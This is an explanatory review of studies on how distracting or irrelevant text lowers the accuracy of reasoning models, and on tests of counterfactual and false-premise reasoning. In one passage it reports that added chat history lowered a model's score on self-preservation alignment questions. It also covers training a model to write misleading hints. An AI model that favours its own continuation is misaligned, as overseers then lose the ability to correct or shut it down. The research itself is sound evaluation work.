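*Lost in the Noise* tested seven reasoning models on 2,766 questions from 11 datasets. The tasks include answering from retrieved documents, logic and mathematics, tests of alignment (one of them about social bias), and customer-service jobs that require software tools. Each model answered the questions alone and with three kinds of added text:

- random documents, 100 per question, from a question-answering dataset
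- random chat history, made up of 20 conversations on other subjects
- "hard negatives", which resemble the question but don't help to answer it

The retrieval datasets already contained hard negatives. For the reasoning and alignment tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard negatives and then checked that they neither changed the right answer nor revealed it.

The table gives the plain average of each model's 11 scores, in percent.

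| Model | Nothing added | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 74 | 67 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76 | 64 | 66 | 57 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75 | 66 | 61 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73 | 67 | 61 | 54 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 64 | 54 | 54 | 41 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 63 | 49 | 51 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48 | 36 | 37 | 27 |

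These losses are large, but smaller than the "up to 80%" in the paper's abstract. That figure is for the last model in the table and comes from harmonic means. The harmonic mean of n scores is

n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ),

so a single score near zero can pull it down almost to zero. With hard negatives, this model's score on retail customer-service tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, and that one score contributes more than 70% of the sum under the line. By the plain average, the model lost 45% of its score and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 29%.

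Hard negatives hurt performance on some tasks much more than on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 88% to 83% on competition mathematics, but from 75% to 25% on the retail tasks. On BBEH-Mini, a set of logic problems that contain all the information needed to solve them, it fell from 70% to 35%. Random documents lowered its score there by only four points, so the length of the added text can't be the main cause. Related distractors also did more harm than unrelated ones in arithmetic problems and ontologies.

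The paper's main examples don't support its further conclusion that random text is enough to make models misaligned. It cites drops on the social-bias test from 94% to 60.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93% to 33.7% for DeepSeek-R1, but its results table lists those lower scores under hard negatives. With random documents, the two models scored 90% and 87%. Questions about self-preservation provide better evidence, as random chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on them from 84% to 54%.

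Giving the models tools and having them plan in several steps raised their scores when the input contained no noise, but lowered them when it did. The researchers suggest that the models relied on whatever the tools returned and built later steps on early mistakes.

All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them, so the exact losses are now history.

### A reward for finding the useful part

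The researchers then tried to make three of the smaller models more robust. Changing the prompt rarely helped, and fine-tuning on examples usually made the models worse. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, worked better.

The usual reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn it by luck or from memory after reasoning about the wrong text. The Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) also requires the model to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning, and a separate judge model checks this against a reference. The share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell during training.

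The table shows average scores with hard negatives, again as plain averages in percent.

| Model | Before training | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27 | 40 | 42 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50 | 51 | 53 |

RARE improved scores by two or three points over ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper reports a much larger gain of 55% for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but this looks like an arithmetic error. The harmonic mean of the published scores is 44.6, not 55.5, which makes the gain 25%.

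There are two other reasons for caution. The Qwen models' starting scores differ from those in the main experiment, although the paper names the same model versions for both. The researchers also used the same procedure to make the hard negatives for training and testing, so the gains might be smaller with other styles of distractor.

### Why reasoning got longer in one study and shorter in another

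*Lost in the Noise* also sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how similar the distractor was to the question. As similarity rose, the models wrote more reasoning and gave fewer right answers. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models weren't simply writing more because they had more to read. The researchers think the models were examining similar text to see whether it was useful.

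They conclude that extra reasoning makes performance worse when there is noise. The evidence is only a correlation. A confusing distractor could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, and hard questions also tend to produce both.

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found the opposite effect on length. In one test, they put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled "old data", before each of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

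| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy after Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |

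These models are mostly newer than those in the previous study, but stronger ones have overtaken them too.

Reasoning also usually got shorter when the model had already solved an unrelated problem in the same conversation or had to solve two problems at once. The largest reduction was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on science questions that followed another question. Its accuracy on them fell by less than one point, which means much of the omitted reasoning had been unnecessary. But when the same science questions followed text from Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b reasoned 66% less and its accuracy fell by 21 points.

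Most of the missing reasoning was checking. On easier mathematics problems, irrelevant text in the prompt shortened Qwen3-32B's reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12% and its reasoning afterward by 36%. To rule out differences in the reasoning itself, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the prompt and 46% of the time with 16,000 irrelevant tokens. It also rated its confidence in the same partial solutions higher when the irrelevant text was there.

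Less checking doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. After fine-tuning on problems with irrelevant text, Olmo-3-7B reasoned at about the same length with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare as without them, but adding the Shakespeare still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%. Before the fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 91.4%.

Differences in design probably explain much of the contrast between the two studies. Rodionov and colleagues chose Shakespeare so that the models could dismiss it immediately, and the models did so in their few comments on it. A hard negative is written to look useful, so a model may spend time on it.

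The baselines also differ. The similarity groups compare one kind of added text with another, while the Shakespeare test compares added text with none, so both results could hold for the same model. Long additions might generally shorten its reasoning, but similar text might shorten it less than unrelated text does, or even lengthen it.

However, text from the same field as the question does not necessarily lengthen reasoning. gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-27B wrote slightly less after olympiad lemmas and their proofs than after Shakespeare, and were about as accurate. The lemmas were about mathematics but not about the particular problem. A direct test would give one model the same questions under four conditions: no added text, unrelated text, text from the same field, and hard negatives, with all three additions the same length.

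### Steady averages and changed answers

Irrelevant text can have a substantial effect even when average accuracy changes little. In this invented example, a model answers each of five questions many times, with and without added text.

| Question | Right without added text | Right with added text | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 40% | −50 |
| C | 30% | 80% | +50 |
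| D | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| E | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The average stays at 60% because the gains on C and E cancel the losses on B and D. The average absolute change is (0 + 50 + 50 + 10 + 10)/5, or 24 points.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, call this second average instability. If Δᵢ is the change on question i and N the number of questions, the two measures are

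average change = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ and instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|.

The researchers also report the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Chance alone makes both instability and this loss positive, as it does the content effect in the SemEval competition, so they estimated the part due to chance and subtracted it.

The added text was 10,000 tokens of invented words such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa". Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, using each of ten texts twice. These are some of the results, in percentage points.

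| Model and dataset | Average change | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, general knowledge and reasoning | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, general knowledge and reasoning | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, general knowledge and reasoning | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, short factual questions | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, graduate-level science | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
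| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graduate-level science | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

The study also covered Grok 4.20 and gpt-oss-120b. All eight models it tested, including GPT-5.5, are less capable than the best models of December 2026. GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models run without reasoning.

Some of the changed answers were to very easy questions. When asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical line of symmetry, GPT-5.4 correctly chose E with the invented words in front of the question, but without them it chose Z, which isn't a vowel. In another case, it first calculated 22/2 + 9 as 19 and corrected this to 20 only without the added text.

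Different models changed their answers on different questions. On the general dataset, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, although each model's own changes were fairly repeatable. Testing one model therefore could not identify which questions another model was vulnerable on. A model's uncertainty about a question without added text helped predict how much its answers would change, but not whether they would get better or worse.

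Given these results, individual answers may have changed in both directions in the tests by Hoppe and colleagues, even though irrelevant sentences barely changed average accuracy on the original premises. The invented words may not have distracted the models in the usual sense, since even ten tokens of them had a measurable effect and earlier researchers had found that a trailing space in a prompt could change an answer. Comparing the invented words with harmless rewordings of each question would help to separate distraction from a general sensitivity to the prompt.

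The main tests used no reasoning, or the lowest setting for models that can't turn it off. More reasoning made answers steadier. Asking GPT-4.1 for a chain of thought reduced its instability on the general dataset from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the loss on its worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. For GPT-5.4, switching from no reasoning to a low setting brought most of the benefit, and going from medium to high did not reduce the loss on the worst tenth any further. Calculation errors had largely disappeared by then, but the model still sometimes answered a different question from the one asked.

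In the same tests, irrelevant text didn't shorten every model's reasoning. At the high setting, it cut gpt-oss-120b's average reasoning length from 2,041 tokens to 1,631, but GPT-5.5's stayed almost the same, going from 522 to 516, and GPT-5.4's rose slightly, from 486 to 536.

### Interference inside a model

None of these studies explains how an irrelevant sentence can make the right answer less likely. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for a cause in five older models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL. All five are much weaker than newer models, but researchers can inspect and change their internal workings.

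One of their examples is the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which the model should continue with "Berlin". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowers the model's internal score for "Berlin" by 1.1. These scores are logarithmic, so the odds of "Berlin" against a word whose score didn't change would fall by about two-thirds.

The model still has its information about Germany, which can be measured at the word "Germany". The attention heads that pick out relevant answers from the text also mostly ignore the sentence about computers. Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the damage to other heads, which they call intrusion heads. When irrelevant text is present, these heads shift some of their attention to it. They then promote words related to computers and pass on less of the information from the question that supports "Berlin". Their support for "Berlin" falls mainly because of this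 lost information, not because the words about computers count directly against it.

A head divides a fixed total of attention among the words before it. If P is the part of its output that comes from the irrelevant text and U the part that comes from everything else, its output is P + U. Suppose a share a of its attention goes to the irrelevant text. Blocking that attention removes P and spreads the share over the remaining words, so the output becomes

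U / (1 − a).

With a = 0.4, the contribution of the remaining words grows by two thirds.

Blocking attention to the context in about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors on four tasks, including GSM-DC, the arithmetic benchmark with measured numbers of distractors. The researchers chose the heads using simple factual prompts, so the result suggests that different tasks share part of a mechanism. Blocking 20 heads recovered only 31%, probably because some of the additional heads also carry useful information.

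The method needs someone to mark which part of the prompt is context, and it recovers only part of the loss. None of the five models had reasoning training, so the experiments don't show whether intrusion heads also make a reasoning model stop checking its work or spend time on a hard negative.

### Training against distractions that change

A fixed set of training distractors becomes less useful once a model has learned to ignore them. *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by training one model in two roles. In one role it writes a hint meant to mislead the solver, and in the other it solves the problem with that hint in the prompt. The hints have to change as the solver improves.

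The reward for a hint h on a question q is the fall in the solver's success rate p:

reward = p(q) − p(q, h).

If the solver is right in seven of eight attempts without the hint and three of eight with it, the reward is 0.5. If it is right in only one of eight attempts without the hint, the reward is at most 0.125, so the reward favours problems that the solver can normally solve.

Training improved accuracy even on mathematics problems with no distractors added. The table compares the resulting accuracy, in percent, with that from DAPO, an ordinary form of reinforcement learning, on the same training budget.

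| Model | Before training | DAPO | Training with changing hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.8 | 52.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 56.7 | 60.1 | 63.9 |

The best models of December 2026 are far ahead of these three, but the comparison with DAPO is still useful because it holds the model and budget fixed. Hints written in advance by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, also helped, but less than hints that changed during training.

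The training hints are misleading, often half-true steps towards a wrong solution, so the tests with irrelevant text show whether the training carries over. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the average loss from generated distractors fell from 10.5 to 8.1. It fell from 9.4 to 4.9 on general-knowledge questions and from 19.0 to 16.2 on elementary science. On school arithmetic with irrelevant sentences, the loss did not improve (3.0 before training and 3.1 after). The robustness comparison leaves out the DAPO model, so some of the improvement may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the changing hints.

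## What a failure or a pass shows about how a model reasons

When a model does worse on problems with false premises, researchers usually conclude that it was relying on world knowledge. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The right answer follows from the text of the problem alone.
2. World knowledge is no help with the altered problem, or suggests a wrong answer.
3. The model understands that it should reason from the text, however odd the text is.
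4. The altered problem is otherwise no harder than the original.

Few experiments meet all four conditions. In those that do, a model that reasons only from the text will do equally well on both versions, so any drop in a model's score measures how much that model relies on prior knowledge.

### Blocking answers from memory

Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *ACCORD* that only an implausible premise stops a model from answering from memory. Suppose a model is told that a bird flew over a bridge and is asked what would have happened if the bird had hit it. This altered scene is still ordinary, so what the model has learned about birds and bridges may be enough to answer. They call a counterfactual anti-factual if it supposes something like vegetarian cats, which a model can learn little about from ordinary text.

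Their test starts from multiple-choice questions that common sense can answer. One asks where someone leaving the planet first ends up, and the commonsense choice is outer space. For each of the five choices, a program writes a short chain of absurd statements relating it to the planet. In one version, outer space is part of a watch, which is near the planet. The other four chains each end with a statement that something is not near the planet, so the statements together support outer space. If the chain for "galaxy" or "orbit" is the only one without the "not", they support that choice instead.

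The two versions of the problem have the same number of chains, hops and negations, and differ only in whether the supported answer matches common sense.

GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B all did better when the supported answer matched common sense, regardless of the number of hops or distractors. These models are from 2024, so the scores are outdated, but the test design is still useful.

The statements don't quite settle the answer. The answer also depends on assuming that part of a nearby thing is nearby, and that the first place a traveller reaches is near the starting point. The researchers decided unanimously which kinds of statement could combine in this way. Some low scores may therefore reflect a different judgment from theirs, but this affects both versions equally and so doesn't explain the gap between them.

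ACCORD also shows how easily comparing problems with different numbers of hops can mislead. When Roewer-Després and colleagues compared problems with equal numbers of hops, distractors lowered accuracy slightly. Without that control, accuracy seemed to rise with the number of distractors, because each problem had a fixed number of statements per chain, so more distractors meant fewer hops.

### Checking that the model took in the premise

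A model that overlooks a false premise will give the wrong answer even if it reasons correctly. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question that tests whether the model has understood the altered condition. For arithmetic in base 9, which has no digit 9, they asked for the number after a given one. The number after 18 is 20, and a model that answers 19 is still counting in base 10.

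For logic, the prompt gives premises such as "All corgis are reptiles" and asks whether that sentence or "All corgis are mammals" is definitely true. The main task used 81 problems from FOLIO, which Bansal and colleagues later reused. The possible answers were necessarily true, necessarily false or neither. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the main-task results are with a chain of thought.

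| Model | Original premises | Altered premises | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| PaLM-2 | 88.9 | 74.1 | 70.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.4 | 42.0 | 90.3 |
| Claude 1.3 | 40.7 | 17.3 | 55.2 |

The check has two options, so Claude's 55% is close to guessing, and its drop on the main task is weak evidence about its logic. GPT-4's drop is more informative. It got 80 of the 81 original problems right and 67 of the altered ones, 13 fewer. Each altered premise had its own check, and GPT-4 failed 8 of the 310. Those 8 premises can belong to at most 8 problems, so GPT-4 must have got at least five problems wrong despite passing the check on every altered premise in them.

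However, a model can pass the check just by matching text, because the right option repeats a sentence from the prompt word for word. A model that passes may still abandon the premise partway through a deduction.

Wu and colleagues selected the FOLIO problems in which GPT-4 believed all the premises and its belief about the conclusion matched the right answer. A system with GPT-4's beliefs could therefore score 100% on the originals by ignoring the premises and judging whether the conclusion is true. This makes GPT-4's 98.8% on the originals almost no evidence of logical skill, and its 82.7% on the versions with false premises may be its accuracy on any problems where knowledge doesn't help. The drop still suggests that GPT-4 used its knowledge on the originals, but it doesn't show that false premises interfered with its logic. That would require a comparison with problems that use invented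 nouns.

Later researchers built comprehension into the score. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer works. A judge model reads the first 15 paragraphs of each solution and decides whether they reflect the stated conditions. With pₖ = 1 if solution k passes this check and 0 if it doesn't, and cₖ = 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not, the score is

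Σ pₖcₖ / Σ pₖ,

the share of right answers among solutions that took in the conditions. On altered competition problems, the results for an ordinary model and a reasoning model were, in percent:

| Model | Took in the conditions | Right overall | Right among those that took in the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 76 | 46 | 59 |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 82 | 42 | 49 |

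QwQ-32B understood the conditions slightly more often but solved fewer of the problems. With only 34 problems and a margin of error of about seven points on each score, the difference is suggestive at best. If the difference is real, the reasoning model's trouble was sticking to the conditions, which a score for final answers alone would not have shown.

*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the task further by separately scoring whether a model identifies what has changed and whether it works out the consequences.

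### Treating a false premise as a mistake

One can reasonably object to counting every rejected premise as a reasoning error. Someone who reads "every mammal is a cat" may well suppose that the writer got the sentence backwards, and a helpful reader corrects obvious slips. A model that does the same may be reasoning well from a sensible interpretation of the text.

Jang and colleagues found reasoning models doing something similar, which they call input distrust. One puzzle described a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A model interpreted this as temporarily infertile, which turned the problem back into the Fibonacci puzzle about breeding rabbits. Another puzzle included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model treated that statement as a typo.

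In other tests, doubting the question is the right response. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) used questions that lacked a fact needed to answer them. Most of the reasoning models noted early on that the question might be unsolvable, but they seldom declined to answer in the end, so the fault was too little distrust. Whether a model should doubt its input depends on what the user wants, so a test has to make the user's intent clear.

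The objection is stronger against the LogicBench experiment than against false ontologies. One inserted "not" in an otherwise ordinary story about missing a train looks very much like a slip, whereas a page on which sheep are felines, felines are snakes and snakes are luminous has too many odd statements in a row to look accidental.

Clear instructions largely address the concern that a model fails because it misread the task. The models tested with ACCORD tended to refuse anti-factual questions until the prompt included a note that the statements might contradict their prior knowledge and that this was fine. Wu and colleagues instructed their models to assume no other common sense or world knowledge. In both experiments a gap remained after the instruction, so misreading the task can't have been the whole cause. The pilot by McGinness and Baumgartner had no such instruction, so some of GPT-3.5's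 losses on false ontologies may have come from a different reading of the task.

### When the altered task is simply less familiar

Even with clear instructions, an altered task can be harder for reasons unrelated to belief. One is negation, as in the LogicBench experiment. Another is lack of practice, as in arithmetic in other number bases. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98% of the time in base 10 but only 39% in base 9. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its base 9 score rose to 88%. In base 8, the examples raised its score from 60% to 99.9%, closing the gap with base 10.

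So GPT-4 could do most of these sums once it had seen the method, and the original gap greatly understated its ability. Wu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that people might also do worse under unfamiliar conditions when short of time, but not when they have time to think and revise.

They also point out that it may be impossible to make two tasks equally hard. A musician asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. The musician needs the extra step because they know the tune in only one key, so the step is partly a sign of reliance on memory and partly just more work.

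### Which wrong answers a model gives

A model's wrong answers can help separate errors caused by belief from errors caused by general difficulty. For example, 25 + 37 in base 9 is 63. A model that answers 62 has fallen back on the familiar rule and added in base 10, while one that answers 53 has probably forgotten to carry.

In logic problems, a model that guesses because the deduction is hard will make errors on believable and unbelievable conclusions alike. A model that relies on belief will do well when belief gives the right answer and worse than chance when it gives a wrong one. Accuracy on anti-factual ACCORD problems fell below random guessing after only a few reasoning hops. Roewer-Després and colleagues conclude that the models rely almost entirely on memory once a chain is too long for them.

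A simple calculation shows what a pair of scores can reveal. Suppose a model works out a share s of the questions from the statements. On the rest, it picks the commonsense answer with probability m and otherwise one of the other four at random. Let F be its accuracy when the statements support the commonsense answer, and A its accuracy when they support another one. Then

F = s + (1 − s)m and A = s + (1 − s)(1 − m)/4,

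which gives

s = A − (1 − F)/4.

Here are two invented models with the same average accuracy:

| | F | A | Average | Worked out from the statements (s) | Commonsense answer otherwise (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 15% | 37.5% | 5% | 58% |
| Model Y | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 22% | 20% |

Model Y guesses when it is stuck, since 20% is chance with five choices. Model X hardly uses the statements. The calculation doesn't distinguish a model that never finished the deduction from one that finished it and then rejected the result, because both give the commonsense answer. The first needs to get better at deduction, while the second needs to rely more on what it deduces.

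A score below chance doesn't by itself show that a model relied on belief. Without a chain of thought, Claude 1.3 scored 27% on the original FOLIO problems, where guessing gives 33%. The right answers to those problems match GPT-4's beliefs, so if Claude's beliefs were similar, relying on them would have raised its score. Something else must have gone wrong. Perhaps Claude answered "neither" too often.

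Wu and colleagues also looked for the influence of belief in unaltered problems. For all 1,204 FOLIO problems available to them, they asked each model which premises and conclusions it believed, then used a regression to predict from those beliefs which problems it would get right. Models did better when they believed more of the premises and when their belief about the conclusion matched the right answer. Using unaltered problems avoids any difficulty that rewriting might add, but the result is only a correlation, and problems with believable premises may also be easier in other ways.

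The size of a drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of how a model reasons than whether its wrong answers would be right under the real rules. When problems in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used rules contrary to fact, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model, both trained with reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to reciting memorised knowledge and supports the claim with the models' chains of thought. Counting how many wrong answers would have been right under the real rules would make the case stronger.

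### Questions that need some stored knowledge

Outside formal logic, it is often wrong to count every use of world knowledge as a fault, as the tests so far do. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) give the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris, without which it could not work out the answer.

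On yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 90% or more when the premise repeated something true. They scored between 60% and 75% when the premise added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and close to 50% when it contradicted something true. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples hardly improved its score on the contradictory premises.

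These labels are more debatable than those in a logic test. In one example, the premise is that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. The intended answer is "yes", because cacti grow in deserts. But someone could accept the premise and still answer "no", because heavy rain is bad for cacti wherever they grow. The premise changes one fact and leaves open how many others should change with it. Some errors may be disagreements about how much should change, and a score near 50% can't show whether a model was guessing or switching between two sensible readings.

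A second experiment avoids this problem. Yamin and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on invented facts, then fine-tuned them on questions with a counterfactual premise. The networks soon learned to repeat the name in the premise. This worked when the premise supplied the last link in the chain, but the networks never did well when the premise was irrelevant to the question. When the researchers mixed such questions in from the start of training, accuracy approached 100%, so the failure was not a fixed limit of the networks.

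Over-following the prompt is the opposite error to belief bias, and tests that use false ontologies can't detect it. A model that has learned to use only the prompt whenever a premise looks odd would score 100% on problems about luminous sheep but fail the question about Paris.

### What a near-perfect score establishes

Most of the complaints about these tests concern things that give a model extra ways to go wrong, such as negation, ambiguous instructions and unfamiliar content. They make a failure hard to interpret but a pass more impressive. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets nearly every false-ontology problem right despite these difficulties. It can't have been answering from belief or guessing, and the shortcut-blocking distractor rules out the crudest kind of word matching.

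The number of problems limits how much a perfect score establishes. If a model makes no errors on n independent problems, its true error rate is probably below about 3/n, since a higher rate would produce at least one error in more than 95% of such tests. For 300 problems, that bound is about 1%. The bound applies only to problems from the same generator, with the same lengths and sentence patterns.

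A pass is also weaker evidence of reasoning if the model could have recalled the answer. Wu and colleagues note that this can happen when a test only swaps the nouns in a problem. A model that has memorised a problem about dogs can solve a version about headphones by changing "headphones" back to "dogs". They found no good way to forbid this in the logic task and think it may explain the fairly high scores there. Randomly linked ontologies are safer because they have no familiar original. A model can legitimately replace odd words with neutral ones, as logicians do when they write A and B for "cat" and "mammal", provided it then derives the answer rather than recalling it.

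A perfect score with a chain of thought doesn't guarantee the same result without one, because validity and plausibility can still overlap inside the model. It also doesn't show that the model can handle counterfactuals in which some of the facts are missing. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests those with pairs of programming problems. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input, and an input of 3 gave 7. To work out that an input of 5 would have given 9, a model must first infer that the hidden number is 4. In the paired version the hidden number is known, so the model only has to add. On more complex tasks of this general kind, the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect when the hidden value was known and scored below 50% when they had to infer it. False-ontology problems resemble the easier version, since they state everything the answer requires.

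Long, open-ended questions differ even more from short templates. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 65 out of 100. Depending on the model, between 14.5% (GPT-5.5) and 38.8% of the weaker answers drifted from the premise, for example by returning to real-world assumptions. False-ontology tests are meant to detect this error, and these models made it despite being newer than the ones that nearly solved those tests.

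The comparison has its own weaknesses. The judge, GPT-5.4, is closely related to the winning model, and the most common fault was a missing causal step, which is unrelated to belief. Testing the models on equally long questions about real events would show how much of the shortfall comes from the counterfactual premise and how much from the difficulty of explaining anything at that length.
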